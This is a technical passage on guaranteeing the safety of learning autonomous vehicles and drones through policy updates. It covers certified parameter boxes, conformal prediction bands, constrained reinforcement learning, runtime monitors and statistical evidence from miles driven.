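*SafeAdapt* computes a region of safe parameters before new learning starts and keeps every later update inside it. An engineer begins with a policy that is safe on its original task and writes a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an accident. A program then lists every state in which at least one action is unsafe, along with the actions that are safe there. This list is the demonstration data, and the guarantee covers only the states on it.

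A policy passes if its most probable action is safe in every listed state, because the deployed agent always takes its most probable action. This pass-or-fail test is hard to optimise against because its result changes abruptly, so the method instead uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. This total is not enough on its own, because it can rise while the most probable action becomes unsafe. For example, a policy that gives probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 to two safe actions and 0.40 to an unsafe one takes a safe action. If training changes these to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the policy now takes the unsafe action.

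If there are $M$ safe actions and their total probability exceeds $M/(M+1)$, the most probable action must be safe. At least one safe action then has a probability above $1/(M+1)$, while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. In the example, the threshold is two thirds.

The method then searches for the largest box around the starting parameters in which every policy stays above the threshold in every listed state. Nobody can test every point in the box, so the program pushes whole ranges of parameter values through the network, layer by layer, and obtains a range for each output. The calculated ranges are at least as wide as the true ones. The method may therefore reject a safe box, but it can't accept an unsafe one. Training on the new task proceeds as usual, except that after each step the program clips any parameter that has left the box:

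$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(\theta_i,\ \theta_i^{0} - w_i),\ \theta_i^{0} + w_i\big)$$

Here $\theta_i^{0}$ is the starting value of parameter $i$ and $w_i$ is half the width of the box in that direction. Because the box never moves, the guarantee is equally strong after any number of updates. It holds with certainty as long as the sets of states and actions are finite, the labels are correct and every listed state has a safe action.

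The main test was Frozen Lake, a small grid world in which an agent has to cross the ice without falling into a hole. After learning a safe route, the agent had to adapt to a new arrangement of holes. The table gives averages over ten runs. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method, penalises changes to parameters that matter for the old task.

| How the policy adapted | Dangerous states handled safely on the old lake | Safe crossings of the old lake | Success on the new lake |
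|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Clipping to the certified region | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A policy that acts safely in 88% of dangerous states can still fail on most crossings, because a single unsafe action on its usual route can end the crossing. In a second grid world, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, the difference was smaller. The two other methods chose unsafe actions in about 7% of the dangerous states but never picked up a poisoned apple on the old layout. On larger lakes, up to 8×8 squares, clipping kept the old task perfectly safe, with a modest loss of performance on the new one.

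A complete list of states is available for a 16-square lake but not for a road. If five nearby road users are each described by two coordinates, a speed and a heading, and each of these variables takes only 20 values, there are already about $10^{26}$ combinations. The calculated output ranges also get looser as networks get deeper, so the method can certify only a smaller box.

The guarantee also covers only the old task. For a car, this means a winter update could not reduce safety in the dry-road situations on the list, but the guarantee would not cover driving on ice. The box may not even contain a policy that drives well on ice.

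### A band around future motion

Conformal prediction limits the error in a prediction of motion without changing the parameters. It draws a band around a predicted path so that the actual path stays inside with a stated probability. The errors may follow any distribution, so the method doesn't need the bell-curve assumption that the National Research Council distrusted. The data must be *exchangeable*, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when their order changes. Measurements of one process under constant conditions are exchangeable, but they stop being so if the process drifts, because late measurements then tend to differ from early ones.

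Suppose a car predicts a pedestrian's path on each of 99 journeys and records the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions. If the distances are exchangeable, the distance on the 100th journey is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the earlier distances. If that earlier distance is 0.8 m, the car plans to avoid everywhere within 0.8 m of the predicted path.

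This 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 journeys that the car might have recorded, and an unlucky set gives a band that is too narrow. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule, which allows a chance $\alpha$ that a journey leaves the band and a chance $\delta$ that the recorded set was unlucky. With 1,000 journeys, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this rule takes the 939th smallest distance, where the simpler rule would take the 901st.

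Small values of $\alpha$ need a lot of data. The stricter rule works only if the number of journeys $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\alpha^2}$$

For $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 1.5 million journeys under a single policy. An exact calculation that Cherenson and Panagou use lowers the minimum to about 3,000, but for $\alpha = 10^{-9}$ the minimum is still about 3 billion. The band is therefore useful for ordinary deviations, but it can't by itself guarantee a risk nearly as low as the aviation ceilings. However, the accident rate can be far lower than $\alpha$, because a pedestrian who leaves the band is not necessarily hit by the car.

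### Widening the band for an update

A policy update breaks exchangeability because other road users react to the car. Pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car behave differently when the car accelerates more sharply, so a band measured under the old policy may not hold under the new one. The dependence is also circular, because the car plans its path around the band, and the pedestrian's reaction to that path determines how wide the band should be.

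Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start with a band wide enough to be safe under the first policy. They run that policy many times, measure the radius $q_j$ that the data support, and calculate how much the next policy could change the pedestrian's movements. The next radius adds that amount:

$$r_{j+1} = q_j + \beta_T\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert$$

The last factor is the largest change in the car's control inputs at any moment of the journey. The constant $\beta_T$ is an upper limit on how far such a change, per unit, can shift the other road user's path over $T$ time steps. Since the new policy itself depends on the new radius, they also need a limit on how strongly the planner responds to a change in radius. Multiplying that limit by $\beta_T$ gives a single sensitivity $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is below one and the measured radius is no larger than the current one, the solution is

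$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa\, r_j}{1+\kappa}$$

For example, their simulated drone flew among five others with an initial radius of 8 m, and the first round of data gave a measured radius of about 1.31 m. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the next radius was $(1.31 + 0.6 \times 8)/1.6$, or 3.82 m. After five updates, it was about 1.02 m. If the measured radius is larger than the current one, a different formula makes the new radius overshoot the measured one. At the same $\kappa$, a current radius of 1.0 m and a measured one of 1.2 m would give a new radius of 1.5 m.

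The clearer test simulated a car and a pedestrian who moved away from it, with 1,000 runs per update. The predictor deliberately ignored the pedestrian's reaction. Widening the band for each update kept coverage at the 90% target while its radius shrank and settled. With recalibration after each update but no widening, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the policy had stopped changing much. A band calibrated only once also lost nearly all its coverage.

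The methods differed less in the drone simulation, where none led to a collision because the other drones had also learned to avoid collisions. The guarantee was also weaker than the 90% target suggests. The researchers used the largest of five radii, one per neighbouring drone. This covers each neighbour with 90% probability, but the probability that all five stay inside at once could in principle be as low as 50%. Measured coverage still stayed above 90%. The proof that the radius settles requires $\kappa$ below one third, so it did not apply to this drone, although the radius did settle.

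Leaving out the widening can be worse than having no margin at all. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) construct an example in which a vehicle moves along a line and must keep its position $x$ at or above zero. The engineer's model has the effect of the control backwards, predicting a velocity of $u$ when the true velocity is $-(1+x)u$. Under the old policy, $u = -0.3$, the vehicle always moves away from the boundary, so every calibration run is safe. The model errors in those runs give a safety margin of about 1.34. The larger the margin, the harder the new controller pushes in the direction that is safe according to the model. Here it applies $u = 1.34 - 0.5x$, which in reality drives the vehicle across the boundary on every run.

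The widening term depends on $\beta_T$, which can grow exponentially with the length of the journey. Part of $\beta_T$ is the sum $1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}$, where $L$ is the factor by which a difference in the pedestrian's position can grow in one step. If $L$ is 1, the sum over 50 steps is 50. If $L$ is 1.1, it is about 1,160 over 50 steps and about 138,000 over 100. The band then becomes far too wide to drive around, unless each update is tiny. An engineer can get a smaller value by estimating $\beta_T$ from data, but the guarantee then also depends on that estimate.

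The alternative is to cap the update so that data from the old policy remain informative. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the new policy's risk before anyone runs it, by weighting each recorded outcome by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. The method then finds the largest ratio that keeps the estimated risk within the allowed level. To keep the ratio within that cap, the agent randomly discards some of the actions the new policy proposes.

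Picking the boldest policy that looks safe favours policies whose estimated risk is too low by chance. Prinster and colleagues correct for this bias by searching outwards from the safe policy and requiring every candidate along the way to meet the limit with a conservative adjustment.

The method was tested on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules, under the assumption that the environment stays the same. Driving is harder because each action affects the next situation, so the ratios between new and old action probabilities multiply along a journey. If a new policy made each action 1% more likely than before, a sequence of 1,000 actions would become about 21,000 times more likely. A cap on the ratio for whole journeys would therefore allow only very small changes to the probability of each action.

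Vehicles in a fleet or drone team are affected by the same weather and traffic and by each other's mistakes, so their results are not independent. Cherenson and Panagou give each mission a single score, so that only the missions have to be independent. The score can allow for a set number of failures, for instance by requiring only four of five robots to track a target within their limits. They demonstrated the method on robots that carried a load together, flew in formation and tracked a target.

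### A guarantee over a whole sequence of updates

Widening the band protects one update at a time. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit that holds for every policy in a sequence. They define a safety function $V_1(\theta)$ that is zero or negative when the policy is acceptable. It could be the probability of a collision in one episode minus the highest probability that the developer allows. The ordinary learning signal $V_0(\theta)$ is a cost that training should reduce. Each update moves the parameters in the direction $\xi$ that solves

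$$\min_{\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert \xi + \nabla V_0 \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad c_1 V_1 + \nabla V_1^{\top}\xi + \tfrac{c_2}{2}\lVert \xi\rVert^2 \le 0$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The objective asks for a step close to the one that would improve performance fastest. When the policy is well inside the safe region, $V_1$ is strongly negative and the constraint leaves plenty of room. Near the edge, the constraint stops the step from making the policy much less safe.

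The training program has to estimate $V_1$ and its gradient from a limited number of runs, so each update has some chance $\delta$ that the estimates are badly wrong. If the first policy is acceptable, the theorem states that with probability at least $1 - K\delta$, all the policies up to update $K$ satisfy

$$V_1(\theta_t) \le \bar c$$

The tolerance $\bar c$ combines sampling error with any bias in the estimates. A developer who knows $\bar c$ can tighten the original limit by that amount to keep the policies within the true limit.

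The number of runs that the theorem requires per update is enormous for a large network. The requirement includes the condition

$$N \ge \frac{2dB^2\ln(4d/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $B$ is the largest possible value of any component of a single run's gradient estimate, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted sampling error. For a million parameters, $B = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.00002$, that is about 520 billion runs. At ten seconds each, they would amount to roughly 165,000 years of simulated experience for one update.

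Mestres and colleagues used far less in practice, and they acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the conditions on the number of runs or the step size. They also had no tight estimate of the bias in their gradients. The experiments therefore test the algorithm, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the resulting robots.

The researchers trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, to walk, squat and crawl in simulation. The physical safety limits included keeping the base of the body at least 0.67 m high while walking and 0.4 m while squatting. Across five runs per method, the constrained algorithm broke the limits much less often than standard reinforcement learning with the same performance objective. On the squatting task, it was safer than two established constrained methods, and it performed better than one and about as well as the other. Standard learning with a penalty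 for unsafe behaviour could match it, but only after they tuned the penalty for the task.

For the aerial trial, they trained a policy that steers a Crazyflie, a very small drone, towards a target that moves every five seconds, while some obstacles wander and others fly straight at the drone. The algorithm kept violations low throughout training and performed about as well as standard learning. The researchers then transferred the policies to the physical robots. The humanoid performed its movements, and the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. All the updates had happened in simulation, so neither robot was still learning during the hardware trials. Demonstrations on hardware also can't confirm that the probability of failure is small.

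### The error budget

The confidence of $1 - K\delta$ falls in a straight line with the number of updates. This comes from the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

$$P(\text{at least one failure in } K \text{ updates}) \le \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_K$$

If each of 500 updates has a 0.001 chance that its guarantee fails, the chance that at least one fails may reach 0.5. To hold that chance to 0.01, the developer has to keep each update's chance to 0.01/500, or 0.00002.

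| Chance of a failed guarantee per update | Upper limit over 500 updates | Actual chance if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 0.00002 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |

The union bound holds however the failures are related. Assuming they are independent would improve the bound only slightly with a loose budget and hardly at all with a tight one. Few developers could justify that assumption, since consecutive updates use similar data and the same training program.

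When a guarantee fails, the proof no longer covers the policy, though the policy may still be perfectly safe. Accidents can also happen while the guarantee holds, at whatever rate the safety limit allows. A developer therefore needs separate limits on the probability that a guarantee fails and the probability of an accident during a journey.

Reducing δ, the failure probability allowed in the proofs, requires only moderately more data. In the condition on $N$, reducing $\delta$ from 0.001 to 0.00002 raises the number of runs by only about 18%, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. For the conformal band, the number of journeys needed to keep the correction the same rises by about 57%. The 2025 conformal simulations allowed a $\delta$ of 0.05 at each update. Over 20 updates these add up to 1, so the bands had no guarantee for the whole sequence.

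Tightening the budget for the journeys takes far more data, since even the exact calculation needs ten times as much for each tenfold reduction in $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, if a car makes 1,000 journeys between updates, the pedestrian may leave the band on about 100 of them.

A learning system may have no final update to plan for. The developer can then give later updates smaller shares, for example

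$$\delta_n = \frac{6 \times 0.01}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

which add up to exactly 0.01 however long learning continues. The 500th update then gets a share of about 0.000000024. Fleet size also uses up the budget. If 1,000 vehicles each make 500 updates of their own, holding the total for the whole fleet to 0.01 leaves 0.00000002 per update. A fleet that shares one set of parameters needs to cover only 500 updates, but a failure would affect every vehicle at once.

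Certifying a fixed region of parameters avoids this arithmetic, because one proof covers every later update. However, such a proof is hard to obtain for a realistic network.

### Reachable sets and runtime monitors

Engineers can also bound the vehicle's motion without assuming anything about its policy. A *reachable set* contains every state the vehicle could reach within a given time, under any control its actuators can produce and any disturbance in an assumed range. If the set contains no dangerous state, the vehicle is safe for that time whatever the policy chooses. Otherwise, a runtime monitor has to check whether a fallback controller could still prevent the danger, and switch to that controller before it is too late.

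Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin were developing the idea for flight control by 2002, according to *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013). The idea resembles Carnegie Mellon University's Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller backs up a complex one. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work with teams of AI agents, traces the pattern's later use in aircraft flight control and autonomous spacecraft.

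Clark and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart. One flies straight, while the other can continue, turn left or turn right. For each choice, a program computes every relative position that would lead to a conflict. Some positions are dangerous if the second aircraft continues but safe if it turns left. Others are dangerous whatever it does, so the monitor has to act before the aircraft reach one of them.

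It is often impossible to calculate exactly which states a system can reach. Clark and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can always decide whether a system will reach a given region, even in a simple class of systems whose variables change at only two constant rates. Engineers therefore calculate a larger set that is certain to include all the reachable states. This is safe, but it makes the monitor intervene more often than necessary, and a very cautious monitor would let the policy use little of what it learns.

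In an invented example, a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback brakes at 6 m/s², and the monitor takes 0.2 s to hand over control, during which the learned policy might accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In the worst case, the car covers 4.1 m and reaches 20.6 m/s before the fallback starts, then needs another 35.4 m to stop. The monitor must therefore start the handover while the obstacle is at least 39.4 m away. Calculating this distance doesn't require the neural network, so a policy update doesn't change it.

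The road surface does change the stopping distance. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the distance is 74.8 m. A monitor that still acted at 39.4 m would let the car hit the obstacle at about 14.6 m/s, or 33 miles an hour. The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If it relies on the same learned vision system as the policy, an update to that system changes the monitor as well.

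The accident rate depends on the policy even when the monitor works as designed. Suppose the policy needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours and the monitor or fallback fails on one rescue in 10,000. The vehicle then has an accident about once in 10 million hours. If later updates make the policy worse, so that it needs rescuing every 10 hours, the rate rises to one accident in 100,000 hours with the same monitor. *SafeAdapt* raises the related concern that filters on a policy's actions can hide that the policy has forgotten how to behave safely. Developers should therefore record how often the monitor intervenes and treat a rising rate as a warning that the policy may be getting worse.

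A design fault in the monitor could also affect a whole fleet at once. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failures is software faults shared by identical copies. The usual defence is to use versions with different designs, which for vehicles would mean more than one kind of monitor.

### When the assumptions fail

The main objection to all these methods is that open roads and airspace violate their assumptions. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, note that pedestrians and drivers change their behaviour with traffic density, visibility and social norms. Conformal guarantees for a car among them then no longer hold, even if the car's policy stays the same. The paper's planner, which combines a generative model with a more robust form of conformal prediction, stayed safe under a range of such shifts, but it was tested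 in a simulator. Guarantees for certified regions also fail when a vehicle meets a state outside the demonstration data, and those for reachable sets fail when a gust exceeds the assumed maximum.

A vehicle can monitor the assumptions behind a guarantee as well as its own motion. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* accepts that design-time proofs cannot cover everything in an open environment. It proposes that the learned controller hand over to the fallback when the assumptions behind its guarantee no longer hold.

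This works well for physical assumptions that sensors can check in time. An aircraft can compare the measured wind with the range in its model, and a car can slow down when its tyres start to slip. But the fallback must itself be safe in the new conditions. A braking controller designed for dry roads, for example, does not help much on ice.

Statistical assumptions are harder to monitor because a violation shows up only over many journeys. Suppose the share of journeys on which a pedestrian leaves the band doubles from 10% to 20%. An alarm that sounds at 16 or more such journeys in 100 would detect the change about 87% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 4%. If the rate instead doubled from one in a million to two in a million, a similarly reliable alarm would need about 10 million journeys, during which a learning system might update its policy many times.

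The limit $\beta_T$ is an assumption about how people will react to a policy that no vehicle has yet run, so nobody can fully check it in advance. A developer can depend on it less by keeping each update small, since the band widens in proportion to the change in the policy, and by measuring the band again before the next update. This slows learning and requires a new set of journeys for every update.

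## Statistical inference from miles driven and hours flown

An assessor who doubts the assumptions behind a proof can instead count the miles or hours a vehicle has operated and the failures it has had, then work out which failure rates could plausibly have produced that record. This method works without a model of the neural network or of how it learns, but it requires a very large number of miles. Its basic form also assumes that the failure rate never changes.

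### What a failure-free record shows

Suppose that every mile has the same probability $p$ of a failure and that one mile has no influence on another. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the length of a clean record that would be surprising from a vehicle with failure rate $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

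A developer therefore needs about $3/p$ failure-free miles to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below $p$. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied this to the 2013 US road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing an airliner against the ceiling of one occurrence per billion hours for a catastrophic failure condition would take about three billion failure-free hours, or about 900 years for 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,300 hours a year.

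The 95% means that a vehicle with a failure rate of $p$ or worse would produce such a clean record at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the vehicle is safe, which also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand.

The test is also hard for a safe vehicle to pass. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The chance would be 22% for a car twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe. For this reason, Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed when some failures occur.

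| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

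The mileages in the last row give the developer an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For deaths, driving 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion would lower that chance to 50%.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that a car was safe enough before it went on sale. Waymo's driverless taxis have since covered a distance comparable to the 275 million miles, but in public service and with changing software, so the miles were not all driven under one policy. The human death rate also changes, so the benchmark could be out of date by the end of a 12-year test.

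### The same limit in aviation software

Butler and Finelli had reached this conclusion about flight software more than 20 years earlier, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Running a single copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies together would reduce the wait to about 114 years, but one failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

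Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem with Bayesian inference. They described the assessor's prior knowledge of the failure rate with a gamma distribution, which acts much like an imaginary earlier record of $a$ failures in $b$ hours. If the real system then has $x$ failures in $t_0$ hours, the expected failure rate becomes

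$$\frac{a+x}{b+t_0}$$

After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of at least $t$ more is

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^{a}$$

For an assessor with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini reduce this probability to $t_0/(t_0+t)$. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure then has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, and about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. An assessor can give a system an even chance of a billion failure-free hours only after seeing it run that long without a failure.

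Better statistics can't remove this limit, because the record doesn't contain enough information. Littlewood and Strigini also considered adding evidence from proofs, good engineering practice and earlier products. They expected this evidence to raise the reliability that an assessor could justify, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed. They also rejected exempting software from numerical targets. They argued that if the one-in-a-billion figure came from a risk analysis, it has to cover every cause of failure, including the design mistakes for which the FAA sets no probability.

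### Adding what the assessor already knows

Prior knowledge has the most influence when the record contains no failures, which is also when it is hardest to check. An assessor may be able to defend a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the developer met its target", based on tests of the car's safety systems and experience with similar products. But a standard Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and the assessor has to invent most of these.

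*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids the invention. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the mathematics searches all the prior distributions consistent with that statement for the one that gives the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. Let $c$ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering target $p_0$, and let $p$ be the higher rate that the developer wants to rule out. When the record has no failures, the least favourable prior puts probability $c$ exactly at $p_0$ and the rest just above $p$. A rate just above $p$ is unacceptable but produces clean records more often than any other unacceptable rate, so it is the hardest to rule out. The confidence after $n$ failure-free miles is then at least

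$$\frac{c\,e^{-p_0 n}}{c\,e^{-p_0 n} + (1-c)\,e^{-pn}}$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln\big(19(1-c)/c\big)}{p-p_0}$$

Zhao and colleagues took $p$ from the 2013 human death rate and set the target at one hundredth of that rate. A developer with a prior confidence of 90% needs 69 million failure-free miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, while one with a prior confidence of 10% needs 476 million.

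The formula also shows how much the required mileage depends on $c$. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no miles at all, but it is unclear whether anyone can justify that much confidence before the car has driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of it could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a stop. A clean record, however long, can't support a claim of a rate below the target $p_0$, because the assessor never offered any reason to believe in one.

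A single death greatly changes the number of miles required. After one death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles in all to support a claim of less than one death per 243 million miles. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand gives 1.15 billion.

The least favourable prior for one question may be favourable for another, so an assessor who reuses a conservative prior to calculate, say, the expected number of deaths can get an answer that is too optimistic.

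Assuming that miles are independent can also create false confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that if an assessor has some doubt about independence, that doubt eventually undermines the confidence gained from failure-free driving. An extremely safe car would produce a very long clean record, but so would a less safe car whose good miles came in long runs. Surprisingly, a few failures can help, because they give the assessor some evidence about how failures cluster.

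### The same policy on harder roads

A single failure rate is an average over conditions, and it can change when the policy does not. In an invented example, a car fails once in 10 million miles in easy conditions and once in 100,000 miles in hard ones. If 5% of its miles are hard, the overall rate is

$$0.95 \times 10^{-7} + 0.05 \times 10^{-5} \approx 6.0 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one failure in 1.7 million miles. If the share of hard miles rises to 30%, the rate becomes about $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$, or one failure in 330,000 miles. That is about five times as high, with exactly the same software.

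The hard miles also take longest to collect. By the rule above, the developer needs 300,000 failure-free hard miles to support the figure for hard conditions. Since hard miles make up 5% of the total, the cars have to drive 6 million miles to collect that many.

Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, separates the two things that the average mixes together. He divides the operational design domain into conditions, such as motorway driving in rain, and writes the overall accident rate as

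$$q = w_1q_1 + w_2q_2 + \dots + w_mq_m$$

where $w_i$ is the share of miles in condition $i$ and $q_i$ is the accident rate there. The assessor knows neither set of numbers exactly and updates each separately.

The assessor first infers the operational profile, which is the share of driving done in each condition. A Dirichlet distribution describes the uncertainty about these shares, which add up to one. It has one parameter $\alpha_i$ for each condition, and the expected share is $\alpha_i$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. When the car drives $N_i$ miles in a condition, the assessor adds $N_i$ to $\alpha_i$, whether or not any accidents occurred.

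The second inference concerns the accident rate in each condition. Popov describes each rate with a Beta distribution with parameters $A_i$ and $B_i$ and mean $A_i/(A_i+B_i)$. After $r_i$ accidents in $N_i$ miles, the assessor adds $r_i$ to $A_i$ and $N_i - r_i$ to $B_i$. Combining the two sets of distributions gives a distribution for the overall rate, from which the assessor can calculate the probability that the rate exceeds a safety limit.

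Because the two inferences are separate, they can use different data. In Popov's proposal, each car estimates its operational profile from its own journeys, since no other car drives quite the same mixture of roads. The accident rates come from the whole fleet, which collects miles in each condition much faster. The manufacturer gathers the counts, updates the rates and sends them back to the cars. A car can then get a warning if its mixture of roads puts it over the limit, even if the fleet as a whole is within it.

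Popov demonstrated the method on an artificial example with five conditions and five cars. All the cars began with the same expected profile and the same accident rates, which together gave about 2.3 accidents per 1,000 miles. Each car then drove 100 miles. Car 1 drove mostly in the safer conditions, while car 3 drove 45 of its miles in the most dangerous one. Popov plotted whole distributions, but the table shows only the expected accidents per 1,000 miles, calculated from his inputs, if no car has an accident and if car 3 has two.

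| Forecast for | No accidents, own data only | No accidents, fleet data | Two accidents, own data only | Two accidents, fleet data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Car 3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Whole fleet | | 2.5 | | 3.2 |

When no car has an accident, car 3's forecast still gets worse, because 100 accident-free miles provide little evidence about its accident rates but a lot about where it drives. Car 1 learns from car 3's two accidents only if the cars share data. The fleet average of 3.2 doesn't describe car 1 or car 3 well.

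Popov found no real data to test the method on. The accident databases he examined in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany were not detailed enough. The method needs the miles driven in each condition as well as the accidents, and cars that can reliably identify which condition they are in.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that the type of failure matters as well. A runtime monitor can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. If the log records only that the monitor was wrong, an assessor who tries to be cautious about the missing detail may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. That detail can be difficult to get, because when a car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

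The method also assumes that learning about the accident rate in one condition reveals nothing about the others. Popov tested this by making the rates rise and fall together. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the overall rate in his example doubled. He suggests that a change of driving policy, for example, could affect the rates in several conditions at once.

Popov considers his approach better than any based on a single rate, including conservative inference, because a single rate can't reflect a change in conditions. But he has to choose a complete prior distribution for each condition, which conservative inference was designed to avoid. When the data contain few accidents, those choices can strongly affect the results. His method is more convincing for detecting that a car has moved to riskier roads than for establishing a very low accident rate.

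### How many old miles count after an update

Everything so far assumes that the policy stays the same. Butler and Finelli point out that if it changes over time, a tester has to estimate a separate failure rate for each time of interest, which takes even more testing. A strict assessor would restart the count of miles after every update, while a lenient one would add all the miles together, as though the policy had never changed.

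Zhao and colleagues suggest one defence of the lenient approach. If a separate, unchanging safety system catches nearly all the policy's mistakes, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the policy learns. They call this only a first approximation, because a changed policy makes different mistakes, and the safety system may be worse at catching the new ones.

*Reliability-growth models* estimate a trend from the failures of earlier versions. An engineer tests a program until it fails, fixes the fault and tests it again. The model fits a curve to the lengthening times between failures and extends it to the latest version. This works for modest reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini thought that in many cases it was possible to make accurate predictions and to know when to trust them.

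Testing and fixing faults becomes impractical for reaching very low failure rates because the most frequent faults appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it brings a smaller improvement. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a military command system whose estimated mean time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from an experimental program to the reliability that a flight-control system would need. Engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

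The models also assume that fixes work, or at least that failed fixes average out. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix could make a system worse by any amount. This objection is serious for neural networks, because an update changes weights that many situations share and rarely just repairs one known fault. Some developers report how often a human driver takes over from the car, and the rate often falls as the software improves. Zhao and colleagues accept such trends for planning but reject them as a basis for safety claims.

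A more cautious approach uses the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues call this confidence $\phi$ and apply conservative inference to both versions together. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. The new version needs the following record to support the same claim.

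| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though the assessor thinks it is probably better. This is because the least favourable prior puts all the remaining doubt on the case where the old version was almost perfect and the new one is just worse than the limit. An almost perfect old version would have had a clean record anyway, so only new miles can reduce this doubt. By the same formula, the requirement at 80% confidence never falls below about 160 million miles, however long the old record is. Beyond a certain point, more old miles raise the requirement.

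The important number is therefore $\phi$, and it has to come from somewhere. One source is the developer's history of updates. Littlewood and Strigini give a simple formula for a method that has succeeded in all of its $k$ past uses. For an assessor with no other knowledge, the probability that it succeeds next time is

$$\frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

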